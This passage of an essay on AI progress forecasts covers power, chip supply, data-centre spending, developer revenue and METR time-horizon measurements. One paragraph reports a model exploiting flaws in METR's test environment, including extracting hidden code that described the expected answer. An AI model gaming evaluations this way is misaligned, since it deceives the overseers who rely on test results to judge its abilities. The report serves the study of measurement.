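Epoch then estimated how much power one developer could get. It expected US data centre capacity to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with other uses taking 60 and leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 gigawatts, enough for the 6-gigawatt run. The power would come from several sites, which would have to exchange model updates during training. Epoch concluded that the connections between them could be made fast enough.

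Electricity is not very expensive compared with chips. Even if developers had to pay for new gas power stations, power in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Time is the harder constraint, since a transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete and new power stations in the US had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

The bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into a finished AI chip. Making the processors themselves was less of a constraint, because Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Epoch expected production of AI processors to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

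The amount of text on the web limits the data available for training. Epoch estimated that the web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data would allow a model 30 times larger and about 900 times the computation. Images and video could roughly triple the stock of data, though it isn't clear how much they would improve a model's use of language.

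Latency, the last limit, is the delay before a result is ready. A model learns from its training data in batches and must finish one before it starts the next. Larger models have more layers, and each layer adds a short delay to every batch. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data adds little to what the model learns. This limits how much training fits into nine months, the longest run Epoch considered, however many chips a developer owns. The limit is far above the amount needed to stay on trend in 2030.

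Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, with power the first constraint and chips the second, but its estimates range widely enough to allow a different conclusion. At its lowest estimate of the power available across several sites, the largest possible run would be a tenth of that size. Growth of fourfold a year would reach that limit in 2028, about 20 months before it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power supply could also grow faster than Epoch assumed, because Epoch relied on the plans of utilities and independent analysts and did not allow for an all-out effort to build more.

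### Six objections to continued scaling

Epoch returned to the subject in 2025, in a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. It predicted that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The summary article, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, answers six objections:

- **More computation may stop improving the models.** Epoch accepts that this could happen but saw no clear evidence of it, since recent models had made large gains on tests and in revenue.
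- **Training data may run out.** There is enough public text written by humans to last until at least 2027, and models can generate more data themselves.
- **There may not be enough electricity.** Epoch did not expect this to be a bottleneck before 2028. After that, developers could use solar panels with batteries, gas generators off the grid, and training spread over several sites.
- **Investors may stop paying.** There was little sign of this, and Epoch argued that revenue, if it kept growing at its recent rate, would match the cost.
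- **Developers may turn to more efficient algorithms instead.** Algorithms have been improving all along while training compute grew. A sudden improvement would probably encourage developers to use more computation, because each operation would achieve more.
- **Companies may need their chips to run models instead of training them.** Training and running models (inference) use comparable amounts of computation, and Epoch expected both to grow together.

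The reply about inference depends on a trade-off between training and inference. According to Epoch AI, developers can often use ten times as much computation for training and then need only a tenth as much for inference to get the same quality of answer. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. It could get the same results with 10 units for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. A company that moved nearly all its chips to inference would therefore be wasting most of them. The argument is good as long as the trade-off holds, which Epoch says is hard to forecast.

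The reply about data is less certain. Epoch cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to generate trillions of tokens for further training. The method works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch does not claim to know how far it extends to subjects without such checks.

The new report also raised the power estimate for the largest training runs of 2030, from 6 gigawatts in the 2024 analysis to about 10, but said that developers might not get beyond the low gigawatts by then.

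I find most of these replies reasonable individually, but the trend will continue only if none of the six problems stops it. Several small risks can add up to a substantial one, as with the five steps from a growth curve to a dated event.

### Why larger projects may slow growth

Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that growth in computing power would probably slow soon, because larger projects take longer to complete.

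The argument begins with investors. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing power would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for one all at once. They will pay for a smaller increase, wait until the company has released a product, see what it earns and then decide about the next step. Each step therefore takes at least as long as the project's lead time, the time between planning a project and putting its product into use. Lead times depend on what a developer has to build:

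| Investment in computing power | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

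Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. After adjusting for lead times, Epoch puts the date at about 2035.

Adding a year of lead time per tenfold increase can cause a five-year delay, even though growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because the delays accumulate. An increase of 2.2 times is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each such step adds about four months to the lead time of every later step. If the first step takes 16 months instead of 12, the second takes 20 and the fifth about 32, so the five steps take ten years instead of five. This simplified reconstruction roughly matches Epoch's result.

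The delay depends heavily on how much lead times are assumed to grow. Epoch generally assumes they grow by a year per tenfold increase, but in one passage it gives eight months and says four is also plausible. By the same calculation, eight months would delay the cluster by about three and a half years, and four months by less than two.

The best-known counterexample is Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built in 122 days to house more than 100,000 H100s. Epoch would expect a project of that size to take one to two years. Colossus 1 shows that a determined company can build a data centre much faster than usual, but it is weaker evidence about the later stages of the argument, because xAI could buy chips that existing factories were already producing. A company that needs new chip factories cannot shorten the wait in the same way.

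Companies can also avoid some of the delay by starting the next project before the previous one has earned anything. Lead times then postpone the first delivery, but later ones can still arrive at the old pace. Epoch adds that the argument applies to a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share of it.

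The evidence since then does not yet show the predicted slowdown among the largest buyers. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expected to triple its spending on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The lead-time argument had assumed that spending would grow 2.2-fold. One of its examples was Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts that was expected to take until late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI was projecting that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. That date may slip, but the projection has moved earlier, whereas the argument would suggest a delay.

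### The limits in 2026

The 2024 analysis assumed that the largest run of 2030 would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year, according to Epoch AI. If yearly sales grow 2.5-fold a year, total sales will pass 100 million in 2027. If yearly sales stop growing after 2026, the total will pass 100 million in 2028. On this measure, chip production is well ahead of what Epoch thought necessary.

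Chips are nevertheless scarce. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, are the most likely cause. Supply can grow rapidly and still fall short if demand grows faster. Bottlenecks in memory and packaging limit how quickly manufacturers can respond, but the higher price gives them a reason to expand.

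The supply of power at single sites has kept up so far. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If the record capacity for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 6 gigawatts in 2028 and 10 by about the end of that year. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is faster than the usual waiting times for grid connections might suggest. But a 6-gigawatt site would need as much power as some of the largest power stations produce, so its developer could not just repeat the methods that worked for one gigawatt.

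Political limits are harder to plot as a trend. Two utilities challenged Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that the arrangement would avoid shared grid costs. Federal environmental reviews in the US took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Local residents may also oppose a data centre or the power lines that serve it. Opposition to one site matters less if the developer can build elsewhere, and training across several sites makes that easier. National regulation would be a more serious obstacle, and Epoch AI lists it among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend.

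A company can also choose to pause training, and the effect on a forecast depends on whether it keeps adding computing power. Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold a year and it pauses training for three months while its suppliers keep delivering chips. When it resumes, it has 40% more computing power than before, and its next large run can catch up with the trend. The pause delays its models by a few months at most. If the company also stops ordering chips and building data centres, all its later growth in computing power is delayed by at least the length of the pause.

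The limit that seems most likely to matter before 2030 is the share of the world's chips that leading developers can still acquire. Epoch reported in 2025 that one of the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. It expected training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold. Epoch concluded that training still had room to outgrow supply, but if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run's share would reach about 70% in 2030. That is implausible, since Epoch's 2024 analysis put one company's share of all AI chips at between 10% and 40%.

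Supply has grown faster than the report expected. If installed capacity keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the largest training run would need only about 19% of it in 2030. If capacity instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which quarterly additions have been growing, that run would need 47%. Longer training runs would reduce these shares, but the difference between 2.5-fold and threefold annual growth may decide whether the training trend can last until 2030.

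The same problem applies to whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three years.

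Once that room runs out, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. A tenfold increase in computing power takes 20 months at fourfold annual growth and 30 months at 2.5-fold. Epoch calculates that to keep the developers growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

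## Growth in spending and revenue and what limits it

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet together spent about $250 billion on it in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Spending $725 billion would be an increase of about 77% over 2025, which is less than the yearly doubling that leading developers would need from the industry once they can no longer enlarge their share of the world's chips.

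Most of the companies' guidance for 2027 gives no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The exception is SpaceX, which now owns xAI, with a figure of $278 billion for 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America puts the big cloud companies' total for 2027 at up to $1.16 trillion.

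The boom is only three years old. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives slightly different totals from Fitzgerald's, along with the average analyst's forecast:

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
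| 2027 (forecast) | $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 to 2030 (forecast) | $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year | roughly flat |

Someone who extrapolated from the years before 2023 would have missed both the dip and the surge that followed.

### When spending would reach a limit

The US economy produces about $31 trillion a year. Spending of $725 billion would have to double 5.4 times to equal that. At 77% growth a year, spending doubles about every 15 months and would reach this ceiling in about six and a half years, in early 2033. If the economy also grows 5% a year, spending would reach the ceiling about seven months later.

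No country will spend its whole output on data centres, and past investment booms suggest a lower limit. US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. By rough estimates, US telecom investment was about 1% of GDP around 2000, and railway building was 5% or 6% in its biggest 19th-century years. Al Bayan (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs calculation that spending in 2027 is on course to be a larger share of GDP than in any technology boom since the railways. Computing investment would reach 6% of GDP around the end of 2028 if it kept growing by 77% a year and the economy kept growing by 5%.

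Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 and most of the *AI 2027* scenario fall before both dates, so these limits do not refute them. A prediction for 2030 falls before the first date but after the second, so it can come true only with either an investment boom larger than that of the railways or progress from something other than spending. The AI researchers' median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and Epoch's central projection of 2046 for transformative AI are both far later than the two dates. Epoch's projection already allows for an end to the fast growth.

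### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Whether investors keep paying depends largely on revenue, and the two leading developers disclose theirs differently. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, in a prospectus for selling shares to the public. US rules require such a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from executives or unnamed sources. Many are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

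| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, revenue in January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Interim figures in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | OpenAI's chief financial officer |
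| OpenAI, run rate in August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI, revenue in July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic records the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison.

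OpenAI's run rate shows how unreliable such figures can be. In late September a report put it near $70 billion. By November the figure was $50 billion, partly because of different accounting, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. A trend fitted to the September figure would have started about 40% too high.

In October, Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's quarterly growth had fallen from 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. The prospectus broadly confirms this. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), slightly more than the $16.8 billion in the earlier report. Combining it with the other figures that ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) take from the prospectus gives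 this series:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Yearly factor at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% | 4.8 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% | 29 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

The yearly growth factor is the quarterly factor raised to the fourth power, so for the third quarter of 2026 it is 1.467⁴, or about 4.6. Anthropic could hardly have grown 36-fold for a whole year, because its revenue would have passed $1.6 trillion. The third-quarter rate is almost exactly the same as at the end of 2025, before the surge, and is still faster than the threefold annual growth You and Bye use to extend the trend.

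Growth may have slowed further during the quarter. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives $68 billion, barely more than the reported run rate for the end of July. OpenAI's quarter looked better, with revenue up nearly 50% on the previous one, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But its run rate then stayed flat for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Two flat months are hard to reconcile with smooth exponential growth, though they do not show that the market is saturated.

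The two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. You and Bye calculate that if leading AI companies' revenue keeps tripling each year, it will match the size of the present world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, but argue that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy by then.

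### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until 2026 the big technology companies paid for most of their data centres with operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. In June, Epoch AI (2026) fitted exponential trends to operating cash flow and capital expenditure for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by about 70%. At those rates, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the difference between them, would turn negative.

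Spending overtook cash flow on schedule. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), a Reuters analysis, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Spending had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. A Binance Research count, cited in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), puts the third-quarter deficit at about $32 billion, which implies that the companies still had a surplus in the first half of the year.

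This was an easy test, since Epoch made the projection only weeks before the quarter began. Its projections for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch expected free cash flow to turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet had also paid a European fine and built up an inventory of chips to sell, so its deficit overstates the effect of data centres.

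A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the server's useful life, about six years at Alphabet. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch made its projection. A company with positive free cash flow can decide for itself to build more, but one with negative free cash flow must draw down its savings, borrow or sell shares, so its growth can depend on the agreement of lenders and investors.

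The companies first cut payments to shareholders, from 27.4% of operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2025 to 9.3% in the same period of 2026, when Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares. They can save little more this way. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and $12 billion from selling shares.

By a rough calculation, the five companies' need for outside money could grow quickly. If they finish 2026 with $800 billion of capital expenditure and $750 billion of operating cash flow, and both figures keep growing at Epoch's trend rates, spending would exceed cash flow by about $440 billion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028. According to Binance Research, all AI-related borrowers had issued about $419 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 by mid-October. The bond market could probably absorb the 2027 shortfall, but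 the 2028 shortfall would be much harder to finance unless AI had made cash flow grow considerably faster.

### Borrowing against future revenue

AI developers have less cash than the cloud companies, but they have been able to borrow heavily. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annual revenue run rate was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan.

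The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for this one transaction borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and must cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

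Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference in rates. A further $15.2 billion of debt is paying for five data centres, and Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack, the company renting them, stops paying.

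Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, because lenders arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged. It seems less certain for later years, because the guarantees leave much of the risk with Broadcom and Google. Both companies sell chips to the AI industry, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt their sales just when the guarantees came due.

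Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, or 13 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that the company held more cash at the end of June than any non-bank except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. It concludes, however, that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would reach $300 billion a year in the second half of 2027. If growth slowed to 50% a year, it would not reach that level until 2030.

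### Forecasts that growth will slow

Goldman Sachs expects growth in the big cloud companies' capital expenditure to fall from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, when spending would reach $1.4 trillion. Vanguard's figures show a similar slowdown in the average analyst's forecast, with growth of about 42% in 2027 and very little after that. Goldman lists shortages of electricity, labour and memory chips among the possible constraints. Oracle has said that its spending will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). This is better evidence of a slowdown than an outsider's forecast, although Oracle is one of the smaller spenders.

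If spending growth slowed, the computing power added each year would still grow faster than spending, because a dollar buys about 41% more operations each year. Spending growth of 77% therefore multiplies the computing power added each year by about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5, the same rate Epoch found in chip sales. Goldman's figures imply growth of 2.2 times in 2027 and 1.6 times in 2028. At 1.6 times a year, annual additions take about five years to grow tenfold, twice as long as at 2.5 times. A dollar may also buy less than this trend suggests for a while, because memory has become more expensive.

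Even with the slowdown, there would be enough money for a very large training run. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the 10 gigawatts that Epoch expected for the largest runs of 2030 would cost about $380 billion. Goldman's total for 2028 would pay for more than three such systems, but it is less clear whether one developer could secure so much of that money.

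Gartner, a research and advisory firm, warned in October 2026 that companies might have to write off much of the value of up to $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030. Its chief forecaster, John Lovelock, told CNBC that AI revenue would be too low to make the planned spending profitable, and that the industry's computing capacity already exceeded demand.

The claim about present overcapacity is doubtful. Chip rental prices were rising in early 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while supply capacity grew three- to fourfold. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Lovelock's argument about revenue is stronger. Goldman's strategists estimate that users must spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the cloud companies to earn strong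 returns. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. If that market triples every year, it will reach $1 trillion in about a year and a half. At 50% a year it will take about four years, and by then the chips bought in 2026 would be well into their useful lives.

### The case for continued growth

Analysts have repeatedly expected too little spending. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) described a widely shared forecast of 36% growth for the five largest spenders. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 then rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures cited in The Next Web (2026). Intersect360, a market research firm, expected spending on AI data centres to pass $1 trillion a year only by 2040, Techzine reports. The firm counted just over $300 billion for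 2025, about as much as the four largest companies planned to add to their spending in 2026.

Simple extrapolation did better. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected from its trend line that capital expenditure would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. Epoch also calculated that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by mid-2026, but it called the method aggressive, noted that both companies expected slower growth, and saw signs that Anthropic's growth was already slowing. By the second quarter, Anthropic's reported revenue was well ahead of OpenAI's, although its way of counting sales raised the figure somewhat.

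The forecasts of flat spending after 2027 may therefore repeat the mistake in the International Energy Agency's solar power scenarios. But the successful extrapolations covered only a few months, and the dispute is about 2028 and later. Solar power also kept getting cheaper, while the total cost of AI data centres is rising and the companies now need outside funding to meet it.

Revenue gives the better reason to expect more growth. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was only $567 million. On these figures, larger clusters have so far earned enough to justify building more. OpenAI's results are less encouraging. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to a report by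 The Information cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

The cloud companies' sales are also growing quickly. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Some of this is the same money counted again, because AI developers pay cloud companies from their own revenue or from investors' money. This part of cloud revenue would shrink quickly if investors withdrew.

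### What a crash would leave behind

Investors in railways and telecom networks lost fortunes, but trains kept running after the railway industry's financial crashes in the 19th century, and internet traffic kept growing after telecom shares collapsed in 2001. Later owners could buy the tracks and cables for much less than they had cost to build. Intersect360 expects AI to overheat and correct in a similar way, then grow steadily.

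After an AI crash, surviving developers could likewise rent or buy existing chips cheaply. Suppose manufacturers sold no AI chips after 2026. If installed capacity and training compute had kept growing at their recent rates until then, the largest training run would use about 4% of the world's installed capacity. The largest run could keep growing at the same rate for another 8 to 19 months before it needed more than 10% to 40% of all AI chips, the share Epoch thought one company might control. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms, though with smaller budgets.

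The comparison with railways is limited because track lasts for decades, while AI servers have a useful life of about six years. A crash that cut spending for five years would leave the industry with ageing chips and a much slower trend. It might make little difference to a prediction dated 2027 or 2028, especially if the necessary chips were already in place. A prediction for the 2030s that depends on continued growth in computing power would probably slip by at least as long as investors took to return.

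## What more computing power adds to what AI can do

Chips and money matter to a dated prediction only through what the resulting models can do. Most forecasters who quantify those abilities use METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's test set the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

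METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

An AI model then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

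P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (length ÷ H)^k)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The exponent k describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

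The figures below start with those for 2025 that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected from METR's reports.

| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
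| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR changed its task set in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Putting both figures into the formula gives k of about 0.8, which implies a 99% horizon of around half a minute. The 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But the estimate shows why a company that needs near-certain success may get little use from a model with a long 50% horizon. METR has found similar growth rates at 50% and 80%, so requiring a higher success rate may delay a predicted date without changing the growth rate.

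### Why results above 16 hours are unreliable

METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR and whose 2020 thresholds Epoch AI used, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Few of the tasks are very long, and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. When a model passes nearly every task, a handful of tasks determines where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

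The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is from barely longer than Opus 4.5's to about 13 times as long. Cotra still concluded that her forecast had been too cautious. In January 2026 she had given a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, and within weeks Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about half that.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating (METR, 2026).

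METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models did worse where they needed judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

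Both weaknesses matter for forecasts that AI will take over AI research, because that work includes choosing what to investigate, and no computer can quickly check whether the choice is a good one.

### Competing doubling times

Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period they cover. The first estimate in this table is METR's for 2019 to 2025. The next two come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the fourth comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised data from January 2026.

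| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Recent pace, as of early 2026 | 110 days | 10× |
| Since 2024, in METR's January 2026 data | 89 days | 17× |

The last two rows are based on much the same data but differ by a factor of 1.7 in yearly growth, which would compound to a factor of five over three years.

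A plausible reason for the faster growth is that developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training rewards the successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget. While that part is small, developers can increase it much faster than the whole budget, but they can't do so indefinitely, just as they can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips.

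### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A model's expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability score passes the benchmark's difficulty score. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test different models overlap, Epoch AI can place old and new models on one scale even if no single benchmark suits them all.

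The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Index points have no obvious meaning on their own, but Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. The index therefore supports a doubling time of about four months better than one of 89 days.

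This agreement should make forecasters more confident only about progress on tests, because most benchmarks, like METR's older tasks, have answers that a computer can check.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents in its own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

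Naam argues that such data contradict the benchmark forecasts. He estimates an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests. His estimate for Google is 9 minutes. Converting the companies' capability scores into METR horizons gives values 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

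The answer on growth seems to depend on the success rate. If METR's logistic formula describes OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, it gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

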